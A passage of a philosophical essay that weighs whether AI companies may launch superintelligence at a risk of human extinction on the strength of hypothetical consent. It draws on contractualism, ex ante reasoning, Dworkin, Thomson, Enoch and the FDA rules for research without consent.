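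Rawls thought maximin made sense when the chooser cannot trust any estimate of the probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the minimum she can guarantee herself, and faces alternatives with outcomes she could hardly accept. He did not recommend it for everyday choices like this one. Superintelligence fits the first and third conditions well. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be. The second condition is harder to meet because not everyone has an acceptable guaranteed minimum. A healthy person in a rich country can refuse superintelligence and expect decades of decent life, but a person with terminal cancer cannot. If Bostrom's surgery comparison is right, everyone is closer to the cancer patient's position than they tend to think.

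Harsanyi also denies that anyone can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a choice between $100 if a candidate wins the next election and $100 if she loses. Whichever you pick, you have in effect put her chance of winning above or below one half. A person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were nearly certain. This counts against refusing superintelligence however low the risk. It also means that a company that launches it has acted as if the risk were low enough, even if the company never estimated that risk.

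The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rule in between, which gives worse outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. In a simple version, the chooser squares the probability of success, so a 90% chance counts as 81%. An average person using this version would accept a risk of up to about 25% rather than 44%. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* objects that Buchak's case for using such a rule to design a society needs a version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption, and that the assumption is untenable.

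Calling one of these rules irrational probably won't settle the matter. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed more about moral ideals than about decision theory. Rawls wanted to model autonomy and reciprocity between people, while Harsanyi wanted a fully impersonal standpoint. Someone can understand expected utility and still refuse to let large gains for many people cancel out a terrible loss for one person.

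Even on Harsanyi's own terms, the 44% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Rawls objected that the utilities being averaged come from people's attitudes to gambling, which he said have no moral importance. Harsanyi replied that gambles reveal how much people want things. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, he wants the $1,000 very badly. By the same reasoning, a woman who turns down a coin flip to double her lifespan shows how much she values the years she has. Harsanyi's chooser has to imagine being that woman, with her preferences, and being the grandfather who would rather wait for his grandchild's sake. The chooser can therefore use the life-year figures only if people want nothing except more years of life.

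### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

People behind the veil can't object on their own behalf, because they don't know who they are. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon lets people keep their identities in his theory, contractualism, under which an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Reasons for rejecting a principle have to be personal, so nobody may object that it lowers total or average welfare.

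Korbinian Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. A utilitarian would let Ann die if there were enough headaches. Under Scanlon's theory, we compare her complaint with each of the others individually, and none is nearly as strong, so we must save her. Someone who uses this theory to justify superintelligence therefore can't justify the risk to the people it might kill by saying that others would gain more in total.

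Risk complicates the comparison, because one person may have a small complaint before the outcome is known and a very large one afterward. In *Contractualism and social risk*, the philosopher Johann Frick (2015) examines this problem with a case where a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralyzed leg. Another gives every child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. A third fully protects 999,000 children but is useless for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

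The risky vaccine looks bad if we judge it ex post, by how people fare in the end. It will almost certainly leave some children dead, and a dead child has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg. But each child faces only one chance in a thousand of dying, so no child has more than a weak complaint if we judge the vaccine ex ante, by people's prospects beforehand. Rüger notes that Scanlon first reasoned ex post but later changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

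Frick's main argument starts with one child, Ann, for whom a life in full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8, and death 0. The safe vaccine gives her 8 and the risky one gives her 9.99 on average, so a guardian who cared only about Ann would choose the risky one. The same is true for every other child. A doctor who chooses the risky vaccine can therefore tell each child, including those who are about to die, that it was the best choice for them at the time. Frick concludes that an option is the right choice when it gives everyone better prospects than any alternative, a principle philosophers call ex ante Pareto.

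This is the strongest argument for the moral premise. It offers each person a justification without sacrificing anyone's prospects to improve someone else's. If a launch would lengthen every person's expected life, and nobody could offer them anything better, the developer could give the same justification as the doctor, that each person would have agreed to the risk.

Children who die after getting the risky vaccine die of the virus, which the vaccine failed to stop, whereas people killed by a superintelligence would die of something a company had built. Bostrom would reply that aging corresponds to the virus, but many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, and a complaint against being killed may not shrink with the probability of death in the same way as a complaint against not being saved. The doctors also have only a few vaccines to choose from and no time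 to wait. An AI company can usually wait another year, and waiting is often the best choice in Bostrom's own timing models. To meet Frick's test, launching today has to be better for everyone than launching next year, as well as better than never launching.

Rüger thinks the argument fails even in the vaccine case. He changes the third vaccine so that doctors have tested all the children and found that exactly 1,000 would die if it were used, but a computer failure has wiped out the names. Every child now has the same 99.9% chance of surviving as with the risky vaccine, so Frick has to allow it. If somebody recovers the names, Frick has to forbid it, even though the vaccine is unchanged and the same children die either way.

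He then describes a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must let him shoot at either the ordinary box, which kills the person inside, or the other 25, which slightly but permanently disfigures each person inside. If you can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her. But suppose the boxes are opaque. Let a disfigured life be worth 9.5 out of 10. Each hostage can then expect 9.52 if the villain fires at the heavy boxes and 9.62 if he fires at the ordinary one, so each would prefer, for their own sake, that you let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger finds it absurd that Zeta's life should depend on whether you can see through the glass. He also objects that enough hostages with minor injuries can now outweigh her life, when preventing that was much of the reason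 for contractualism.

A defender of Frick can accept the result. Before anyone climbs into the boxes, 26 sensible people might well agree to this rule, just as they accept some risk of death in traffic for convenience. But the example does show how much their agreement depends on ignorance, and this matters for AI. Whether a particular superintelligence will kill everyone may depend on goals that its training has already given it. If so, the 10% risk reflects what people know about the system, as the odds do for the hostages. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes to discount a complaint only by the objective risk, the chance that exists whatever anyone knows. On that view, if a superintelligence was already set to kill everyone, each person would have a full-strength complaint, and the developers' ignorance would not reduce it. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*,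 takes a middle course and counts both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

### Whether each person gains

Economists also appeal to consent given before the outcome is known. In *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*, the legal scholar Richard Posner (1980) argued that judges may choose the rules that create the most wealth, even though some people lose by them, because the losers have in effect consented. Someone who buys a losing lottery ticket has no complaint, and he thought many legal rules work the same way. If insurance is cheaper under a rule that makes victims pay their own costs in car accidents that were nobody's fault, every driver would choose that rule in advance. A driver who later has such an accident has already been compensated through lower premiums. Posner did not think it mattered that nobody had asked her, because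 asking everyone affected by a legal rule is impractical.

The legal philosopher Jules Coleman replied that even the lottery player consents only to the risk of losing, not to the loss itself. This objection is weaker against AI developers, who need people to accept only a risk. A more serious problem is that the lottery player bought a ticket, while drivers who would have liked a rule did nothing comparable. Ronald Dworkin argued that people don't consent to a rule just because it is in their interest. The comparison with insurance is also imperfect, because the injured driver had already benefited from years of lower premiums, while someone who dies in a failed launch may have received none of the promised benefits.

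A defender could drop the word "consent" and argue only that people have no complaint about a rule that improved everyone's prospects. The defender would then have to show that each person gains, not just that people gain on average. With superintelligence, whether a person gains depends heavily on their age. The table compares people with different life expectancies. It uses Bostrom's assumption of a 1,400-year life expectancy after a successful launch, with a 3% discount rate and a constant yearly chance of death. The middle columns give the value today of each person's remaining years.

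| Years a person expects without superintelligence | Value if nobody launches | Value of a launch with a 50% risk | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 16 | 78% |
| 40 | 18 | 16 | 44% |
| 60 | 21 | 16 | 34% |
| 80 | 24 | 16 | 28% |

A launch with a 50% risk would be in the interest of a man who expects nine more years but not of a woman who expects 60, so it fails the ex ante Pareto principle. A launch can pass Harsanyi's test even when it is against some people's interests. In a society split evenly between people like these two, a launch with a 40% risk would raise the average from 14 to about 20, so Harsanyi's chooser would approve it even though the younger half would lose.

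The figures for young people are probably too high, because assuming a constant chance of death exaggerates how many of them would die soon anyway. If the woman who expects 60 years could count on living exactly that long, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 34% to about 15%. She would still benefit from a launch with a 10% risk, but she might not if Häggström is right that the risk is well into double digits. If AI raised life expectancy only to 60 years without making life any better, she would gain nothing and should accept no risk.

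If people value future years as much as present ones, the conflict nearly disappears, because even the woman who expects to live 60 more years could accept a risk of up to 96%. Whether everyone gains from a dangerous launch therefore depends on how much young people care about the distant future, which may vary among them.

When the interests of different groups conflict, Frick looks for the individual with the strongest claim. In one of his cases, a mining company can either rescue Jones, who is trapped underground and certain to die without help, or make the mine safer for 100 future workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones because no single worker has as much at stake.

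Applied to superintelligence, this reasoning could justify a launch for the sake of one dying man. A man with days to live has almost nothing to lose, so a launch with a 50% risk of killing everyone is worth about 16 years to him. A child who expects 80 more years would lose about seven. If these figures measure the strength of their claims, the dying man's is stronger, and since contractualism doesn't add up complaints, it would remain stronger against eight billion children. Very few people would accept that one man's chance of a cure could justify a 50% risk to everyone else's life. Frick could avoid this conclusion, because he allows other moral principles to override his theory when too many lives are at stake. He would let Jones die if the safety work would protect enough other miners. But if other principles can override what individuals would accept for themselves, their agreement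 is no longer enough to justify a risk.

The old could perhaps pay the young to take the risk. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers routine activities that can be expected from the start to benefit some people at others' expense, and argues for compensating those who bear the risk. A car maker can compensate accident victims afterward, but nobody could compensate anyone after an extinction, so the young would have to receive the money early enough before the launch of superintelligence to enjoy it.

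### Priority to the worse off

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person, but he argues that this is a reason to go faster, because the people who gain most from an early launch tend to be badly off already. The old and the sick can't wait for better odds, and the poor and miserable have less to lose. Many moral philosophers and policy analysts hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. In the evenly split society, the highest acceptable risk is 56% if everyone's interests count equally and 64% if the older people's interests count double.

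People in poor countries are younger on average, and young people can wait longer for advanced AI. Bostrom argues that this only partly offsets their shorter life expectancy. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. The difference in age makes the gap in remaining years much narrower, but people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average.

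He also asks whether old people are worse off than the young. They have fewer years left, but they have already had more. To show that past years don't count, he describes a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill them both at 30. There is only one dose of a drug that would let either of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it merely for having lived less. Bostrom suggests comparing whole lifespans instead. By that measure, people who are now around 80 have the shortest expected lives in rich countries, because a child will benefit from decades of medical progress that came too late for them.

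The argument assumes that the launch hasn't failed. If it does fail, the 10-year-old dies at 10 and the 80-year-old at 80, and by Bostrom's measure the child is far worse off. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up worst off, rather than to whoever has the worst prospects, would give extra weight to the deaths of the young in a catastrophe, which would lower the acceptable risk. The case for hurrying on behalf of the worse off depends on judging them ex ante, by their prospects, as Frick's argument does.

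Harsanyi would also warn against giving too much priority to the worse off. In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is medicine for only one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer at most. Under absolute priority for the worse off, the cancer patient would get the medicine. Harsanyi thinks it is common sense to treat the healthy one, who would gain far more. With superintelligence, the cancer patient also stands to gain centuries. But the healthy person could lose decades, so a moderate priority for the sick would not automatically justify the risk to her.

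### A 97% risk and the deaths of 97%

As the previous section mentioned, Bostrom says in a footnote that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader commenting on his paper built an objection on this by comparing two ways of launching a superintelligence. In the gamble, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years. In the lottery, the superintelligence is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and the rest get 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy is the same in both cases, so the simple go/no-go model treats them as equally good and approves both.

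Almost everyone would find the lottery monstrous. The commenter argues that the gamble is even worse for anyone who cares even a little about future generations. The lottery would leave about 240 million people alive, who could have children and rebuild, while the gamble would most likely leave nobody. So anyone who would accept the gamble and isn't purely selfish should accept the lottery too.

Bostrom replied that the model only calculates when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never called a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be wrong for reasons that don't apply to letting technology advance. He also pointed out that many egalitarians would object to the lottery because it gives everyone equal chances but very unequal lives, whereas in the gamble everyone shares the same fate.

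Under Frick's theory, each person's chance of survival cannot distinguish the two cases, because it is 3% in both. The lottery could be wrong under the theory if the victims were known in advance, like the children with the doomed genes, but here nobody knows who they are. The problem remains at lower risks. At a 10% risk of death, the lottery would kill 800 million people, while the gamble would have a 90% chance of killing nobody. The ex ante view still treats them alike if nobody cares what happens to anyone else.

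Someone who takes an ex post view can distinguish the two. Rüger suggests that supporters of this view should consider how likely people are to end up with a serious complaint. At a 10% risk, that makes the gamble much better than the lottery, because in most cases the gamble kills nobody. Concern for the future of humanity is a reason to prefer the lottery, which is certain to leave survivors. Both considerations seem reasonable, but a person's own life expectancy doesn't reflect either of them.

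Harsanyi's chooser imagines being other people, and she could take both into account if those people care about them. A mother may prefer the lottery because it gives some chance that one of her children outlives her, or the gamble because she could not bear to outlive them. On that version of the theory, the defender has to know which outcomes people prefer for everyone, including outcomes they will not live to see, and nobody can work that out from how many years each person stands to gain.

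## The case that imagined consent authorizes nothing

Suppose a defender of rapid AI development could work out exactly what risk each person would accept if they understood superintelligence. A critic could still ask why that matters, when those people haven't accepted anything. In 1973 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this question about Rawls's theory, which relies on a contract that people would make behind a veil of ignorance.

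### The poker hand and the painting

A real contract gives people a reason to keep it, apart from their reasons for signing. If a man agrees to a price and later finds that he miscalculated, it is usually still fair to hold him to that price because he agreed. Dworkin argues in *The Original Position* that a contract someone merely would have signed gives no such reason, because it is "no contract at all".

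In one of Dworkin's examples, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One player wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is going to win. The first player can point out that his opponent would have agreed to throw it in if someone had raised the possibility of a short deck before the game. Dworkin thinks this is only a way of saying that throwing the hand in is fair. If the winning player could show that it was unfair, he would not also have to answer the claim that he would have agreed to it.

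Dworkin also imagines owning a painting without knowing what it is worth. On Monday he would have accepted $100 for it, but nobody made the offer. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

Dworkin's painting example is a good objection to arguments from behind the veil of ignorance. On the discounted figures used earlier, a young woman might accept a 40% risk of catastrophe before she knew her age and refuse it afterward. Holding her to her earlier answer would be unfair in the same way as making Dworkin sell his painting for the price he would have accepted on Monday, before he learned its value.

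But the argument about AI usually asks what people would choose if they knew more, and Dworkin's owner would have sold because he knew less. Suppose instead that an owner turns down a dealer's offer of $100 for a painting he believes is a masterpiece, and the dealer knows it is a worthless fake. The owner would gladly sell if he knew this, but the dealer still can't take the painting and leave $100. He can tell the owner it is a fake and repeat the offer. Likewise, an AI company that thinks people would accept superintelligence if they understood it can explain it to them and ask.

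It also matters why someone would have agreed. Dworkin's poker player might have accepted a rule he disliked because he badly wanted to play and his opponent insisted on it. He can admit this and add that he is lucky his opponent never proposed it. Similarly, some well-informed people might agree to let one company build superintelligence only because they expected a worse company to build it otherwise. They would be giving in, so their agreement wouldn't show that the plan was fair to them.

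Dworkin makes an exception for the unconscious patient who needs a transfusion. His presumed agreement helps justify the treatment, even if he later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor for it. He was already inclined toward treatment when the doctor had to decide, so he lost nothing by not being consulted. People who oppose superintelligence today have no such inclination, and the defender only predicts that they would acquire one.

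### Whether the agreement adds anything

In *The Realm of Rights*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) argued that imagined agreement is not what justifies acting, even when a doctor treats an unconscious patient. Her patient, David, is unconscious with his leg crushed under a tree, and he will die unless a doctor amputates the leg at once. Thomson thinks the doctor may operate because the operation will save David's life and nothing about him, such as a deep religious objection, outweighs that. These facts explain both why David would agree and why the doctor may operate. In her view, his agreement is an "epiphenomenon", a by-product that has no effect of its own.

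Thomson supports this with two variations. A man might agree to let someone cut his throat because he has the mad idea that he killed Cock Robin, the bird in the nursery rhyme, but his agreement would not make it permissible. And if the doctor could shake David awake, David might refuse the operation because he was in too much pain to think clearly. Thomson doesn't think this imagined refusal would make it impermissible for the doctor to save him.

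Thomson suspected that political philosophers make the same mistake. Real people might reject a just rule out of confusion or envy, so philosophers ask what they would accept if they were clear-headed and free of envy. If asked how they know, the philosophers answer that the rule is to everyone's real advantage. But then the advantage justifies the rule, and they could leave the agreement out. The factual premise about AI is open to the same suspicion. If the only evidence that informed people would accept superintelligence is Bostrom's calculation that they would gain from it, then the launch is only as defensible as that calculation, and saying that they would agree adds no further justification.

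Thomson replaces consent with a test of advantage. Another patient, Edward, will certainly die without an operation and will probably survive with one. Even if he dies during surgery, the doctor was right to operate, because the operation raised his chance of survival and survival would have been good for him. Thomson justifies the operation without mentioning consent, and her example is very close to Bostrom's surgery comparison.

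Thomson extends the test to groups with a version of the trolley problem. A lottery assigns six workmen to a railway for the day, five on the main track and one on a side track. A runaway trolley heads for the five, and a bystander can turn it toward the one. Before the lottery, each man has a one-in-six chance of dying in such an accident if the bystander will turn the trolley, and a five-in-six chance if he won't. Thomson concludes that the bystander may turn it, because that morning it was to every workman's advantage that he should. The man on the side track will object in the afternoon, but the only change since the morning is that everyone now knows who would die.

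Thomson's answer is different if some of the workmen always work alone, since turning the trolley makes them less safe. The bystander would also have a strong reason not to touch the switch if the men were deeply convinced that people should leave runaway trolleys to fate. So Thomson's test, like Frick's, would permit a launch of superintelligence only if everyone stood to gain. Her test also requires that nobody have a sufficiently serious objection of another kind. A high risk could put the young in the same position as the men who work alone.

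Thomson herself points out a gap in this account in a footnote. The doctor may operate on David if he is unconscious and had only a passing interest in Christian Science, whose followers reject medical treatment, but not if he is awake and clear-headed and refuses for the same flimsy reason. "I have no explanation for this difference," she writes. The operation would be equally to his advantage in both cases, so advantage can't explain the difference, and a person's actual decision seems to matter in its own right.

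### Deep commitments and the final say

Enoch replies to the redundancy objection with an analogy from chemistry. Various physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. A biologist explaining what the substance does in the body may need to know only that it dissolves, whatever its structure. Similarly, a patient might want a transfusion because she fears death, loves life or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead whatever her reason, what matters is that she would agree.

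Enoch thinks this reply may work when the question is what someone would choose if she were conscious or well informed. It works less well when the question is what she would choose if she were rational, because that already asks what she has reason to choose. The defender of AI asks what people would choose if they understood it, which is the first kind of question, so the reply suits that case better. But if some people understand superintelligence and still refuse it, the defender can't dismiss them as irrational without switching to the second kind of question.

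Enoch then asks why actual consent matters, to see whether hypothetical consent can serve the same purpose. He compares two unconscious patients who would refuse a transfusion, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is afraid of needles. The man would gladly be rid of his fear, but the Christian Scientist's faith is part of who she is. Enoch thinks a doctor may treat the man, but that treating the Christian Scientist would be a kind of assault on her self. He calls the value at stake here nonalienation, which means living by one's own deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve this value because what people would choose under the right conditions can reveal those commitments.

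Consent also protects sovereignty, which means having the final say over one's own life. Enoch imagines that his daughter won't pass him the salt because she worries about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments, and he understands the health risk. But it is his dinner, so she should pass it if he insists. Because he has already decided, it doesn't matter what he would have decided in other circumstances.

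This partly supports the defender of AI. Some people may fear superintelligence the way a patient fears needles, but care much more about living to see their grandchildren grow up. A launch would fit their deepest commitments, and Enoch allows that this can make an act less wrong even when the act remains impermissible. But other people's commitments count against a launch. The grandfather who would rather wait for his grandchild's sake would lose both his say and the thing he cares about most.

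A company that decided alone to launch advanced AI would take away everyone's sovereignty. Enoch considers sovereignty central to politics and calls attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless". A dictator who governs in line with everyone's deepest commitments is still a dictator. A company that correctly predicts what people would want, and then risks their lives without asking them, is in effect a dictator too.

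### A good project and a right over people

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, draws a related distinction between a state's justification and its legitimacy. To justify a kind of state, one must show that it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. But a state is legitimate only if it has a special right to impose duties on the particular people it governs and to enforce them. On the view Simmons takes from Locke, this right comes from the state's actual history with each person, especially that person's free and informed consent. Someone may have excellent reasons to consent and still not have done so. If an army imposed an excellent state on people, the state would be justified in Simmons's sense but would have no such right over them.

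A state can therefore have authority over one person and none over her neighbor. Popularity doesn't give it authority either, or a government could gain the right to rule by indoctrinating its subjects. Likewise, an AI company couldn't gain a right over people just by advertising until they felt enthusiastic.

At best, the calculations of Bostrom and Jones show that a certain kind of superintelligence project would be good to have, but not that a particular company may impose its project on someone who refuses. A defender could reply that Simmons is writing about commands, that AI companies don't command anybody, and that drivers put pedestrians at risk every day without any special right over them. That reply is reasonable for tiny risks, but a company that took a 10% risk with every life on Earth would be making a decision for everyone, as governments do, and on a larger scale than any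 government has.

In *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000), the philosopher Cynthia Stark argues that the critics misunderstand what hypothetical consent is for. Nobody has to agree to a rule against harming people before it applies to them, so a moral theory isn't undermined by relying on imaginary agreement. She also rejects the claim that the agreement is redundant in theories like Rawls's. On her reading, the principles are just because people behind the veil would choose them, so removing the choice would remove the justification.

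Stark agrees with Dworkin, however, that hypothetical consent can't authorize coercion. If a woman promises a man $25 to weed her garden and he does it, he has a right to the money. If he weeds it without asking, he has no right to the money, even if she would have agreed to pay $25. Stark adds that surgery against a patient's will isn't voluntary, no matter how good her reasons for having it.

On this view, hypothetical consent could help lawmakers choose a principle for AI, such as permitting superintelligence only after independent tests put the risk below a certain level. If everyone would choose that principle under fair conditions, everyone would have a reason to accept it. But the government would still need another basis for imposing it on people who objected, such as the natural duty to support just institutions that Rawls relied on. An AI company that goes ahead before any such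 law exists is more like the man with the weeds, though much more than $25 is at stake.

### When refusing would be wrong

In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, David Estlund (2011) defends a theory of what he calls normative consent. Ordinarily, people who consent to an authority come under it and people who refuse do not. Estlund argues that a refusal has no effect if it is morally wrong, so someone who would be wrong to refuse is under the authority just as if she had agreed. She can't complain that nobody asked her, because saying no would not have changed anything.

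Estlund uses the theory to explain why citizens must obey a democracy that tends to make good decisions. He argues that they would have a duty to promise obedience, because otherwise too many people would break the law. As evidence that this is a serious problem, he cites an official estimate that domestic tax evasion cost the US government $353 billion in 2001. He calls the principle a "provisional leap", an assumption worth exploring that he doesn't claim to have proved.

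To apply this to AI, a defender would have to argue that refusing superintelligence is wrong, perhaps because people keep dying in the meantime. If the risk of catastrophe were one in a billion, refusing everyone else a cure for aging might well be selfish. At 10%, it is hard to see what a mother does wrong by refusing to risk her children's lives, particularly if she would accept a safer launch later. At most, normative consent would apply to a launch with a very low risk, or one that waiting would not make safer. Even then, it would support the authority of a democratic government, which could just as well use that authority to ban superintelligence.

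Estlund also recognizes that some refusals count whatever the reasons for them. A sane person who refuses sex has forbidden it, even if her reason is absurd. He doubts that people can block laws in this way, though he leaves the question open. The defender would have to show that exposing people to a risk of death is more like taxing them than like doing something to their bodies, which is awkward to argue after comparing superintelligence to surgery.

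Enoch thinks the redundancy objection is especially strong against Estlund. Whatever makes it wrong to refuse an authority seems to justify the authority directly, so the consent again appears to add nothing.

Estlund's wider theory would make a launch harder to defend, because he holds that even unanimous actual consent is not enough to justify a policy. People change their minds, and he sees no reason to hold a middle-aged citizen to something he accepted in college. He thinks a lasting policy needs a justification that people could not reasonably come to reject. Someone who agreed to superintelligence at 20 could not undo the launch if he changed his mind at 40, and a catastrophe could leave nobody alive to reconsider.

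### What doctors may do without asking

Bostrom's heart patient is awake and has months to live, so her doctors can ask whether she wants surgery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, doctors need the patient's consent even if the treatment is meant to help her, physicians recommend it, other people would benefit, and she agreed to it repeatedly before changing her mind. If she is competent and refuses, they may not operate, however good the odds. The surgery comparison can therefore support offering people superintelligence, but not launching it without their agreement.

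When a patient can't decide for herself, doctors look for instructions she left earlier or for someone entitled to decide on her behalf. If they can find neither in an emergency, they presume she would agree. *Rights and Wronging*, a set of philosophical notes on consent, similarly holds that imagined agreement matters only when nobody can reasonably obtain real consent. A transfusion is not authorized if the patient was conscious, informed and free to choose, and the doctor could easily have asked her but didn't.

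The notes don't specify how expensive asking must be before it stops being reasonable. Deciding whether to risk the lives of eight billion people would justify a very large expense, which weakens the argument a defender could make that consulting them all is far too expensive. Some people have also answered already, including those who signed the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. A doctor who found such a refusal in an unconscious patient's pocket could not presume consent.

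### The exception for emergency research

Superintelligence is more like an experimental treatment than established surgery. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (2011), with a few exceptions, investigators may not use anyone as a research subject without informed consent. According to Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, the general federal policy on human research allows this consent to be waived only when the risk is minimal.

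Those rules would prevent doctors from testing most new treatments on people who arrive at a hospital unconscious. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) created what the agency called a "narrow exception" for emergency research. An institutional review board, a committee that vets studies on people, must confirm that a study meets every condition, and a doctor not otherwise involved in the study must agree. The table compares the main conditions in the eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (21 CFR 50.24) with the development of superintelligence.

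| Condition for research without consent | Superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Subjects' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | True of people with incurable diseases, and of everyone only if aging counts as an emergency |
| Researchers need the study to learn whether the treatment is safe and effective | Developers need evidence too, but a failed launch could leave nobody to use it |
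| Subjects can't consent because of their medical condition | Most adults can |
| Doctors must act before they could get consent from a legal representative | The average person has about 40 years left |
| Researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely subjects in advance | The subjects would be everyone alive |
| Animal and other early studies suggest the treatment could benefit each subject directly | Tests on weaker systems may not show what a superintelligence would do |
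| The risks are reasonable given the subjects' condition and the alternatives | Perhaps for a dying man, much less clearly for a healthy child |
| Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver | True if they would otherwise need consent from every person on Earth |
| Researchers work out how much time they have and use it to look for a representative, or a relative who may object | There is time to consult legislatures, which are the nearest thing to representatives |
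| The board approves a consent procedure and form for anyone the researchers can ask | No such board or form exists for the world's population |
| Researchers consult representatives of the communities where the study takes place and from which subjects come | The second community is humanity, and almost nobody has had a say |
| Researchers publish the plans, risks and expected benefits beforehand, and the results afterward | Companies can publish plans, but nobody could publish results after extinction |
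| An independent committee monitors the data | Companies could arrange this |
| Subjects or their families learn about the study as soon as possible and can end participation without penalty | Companies could tell people, but nobody could leave |

The defender's best case is that the project would be impossible without a waiver, which was Häggström's point about individual vetoes. But under the federal rule, impracticality is only one of the conditions for a waiver, and it doesn't justify bypassing subjects who are able to answer. If a drug trial were impractical because too many competent patients would refuse to join, the researchers would still have no right to enroll them without their consent.

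Companies could meet several of the other conditions by publishing a plan for a particular launch, consulting people in many countries and accepting independent monitoring. Researchers must do the equivalent even for unconscious patients, and the patients' presumed wishes don't excuse them from it. A company that relied on hypothetical consent and skipped these steps would be taking more liberties than those researchers may, even though the people it affects are awake.

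If a board rejects a study under the exception, the rule also requires the sponsor to promptly tell the FDA and any other board reviewing a substantially equivalent study. Under a similar rule, an AI company that failed one safety review could not take the same system to a more lenient reviewer without disclosing the failure.

These conditions show how much the FDA requires before researchers can proceed without consent, even when patients may be dying and can't speak. Failing them doesn't prove that a launch would be wrong, since the FDA wrote them for medical trials and governments can impose some risks that hospitals cannot.

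### Where imagined consent still counts

Hypothetical consent can still be evidence of what is good for people. Enoch compares this to asking what Jesus would do. A Christian can treat the answer as evidence of the right choice without thinking that Jesus's choosing it makes it right. Similarly, if well-informed people of every age and in every country would accept superintelligence, that would be a good reason to think it was in their interest. Lawmakers could weigh this against other evidence, but it would not establish who has the right to decide.

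Hypothetical consent can also stand in for real consent when asking is impossible. Somebody has to choose for people in comas and people with advanced dementia, and it makes sense to consider what they would have wanted. The same reasoning could apply to everyone in an emergency. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid that would kill everyone in three days, and only a superintelligence could deflect it. There would be no time to consult eight billion people, and a 10% risk of death from the superintelligence would be far better for each of them than certain death. Launching the superintelligence would then be much like operating on Edward. Aging and disease also kill nearly everyone eventually, but most people have years in which somebody could ask for their consent.

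## The case that people must actually be asked

Doctors presume that an unconscious patient would consent to treatment because they can't ask her. The people whom superintelligence would put at risk can be asked, and Häggström thinks somebody should ask them. The taxi driver in his example at least asks the family before trying to jump the opening bridge. Häggström writes that Altman has asked very few, perhaps none, of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking. The driver also knows the odds and is responsible for only four lives, so Häggström concludes that Altman has an even stronger duty to hold back.

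He finds one earlier case of people risking everything on Earth. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and judged ignition very unlikely, though in their 1946 report they still called further work "highly desirable". The project had already tested a bomb in July 1945. The atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge didn't know that. They could at least say that they were fighting a war and that consulting the public would have revealed the bomb to the enemy. AI companies announce their plans and talk openly about extinction, so they can't use secrecy as an excuse for not asking the public.

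Häggström's objection still stands even though OpenAI released GPT-5, the model he was writing about, in August 2025 and no catastrophe followed. If the driver had jumped the gap without a word and landed safely, the family would still have every right to be furious.

### When everyone can refuse

In medicine, each patient has a veto, but Häggström, following Sven Ove Hansson, doubts that anyone can extend this to projects that affect whole societies. This problem is much older than AI. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* gives the example of a factory that society needs but whose emissions may disturb its neighbors. Giving every neighbor a veto would let a few people block the factory and others like it, creating "a society of stalemates", but if no neighbor had one, the owners could expose people to a risk they had never accepted.

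A strict veto would also rule out much of ordinary life. Every driver slightly raises the chance that some pedestrian will die, and no driver has permission from all the pedestrians. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers two solutions. Either a risk violates people's rights only above a certain threshold, or people may impose risks as long as they pay compensation. The article finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless somebody can explain where the threshold lies. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suggests looking for the solution in the nature of risk instead of the nature of rights.

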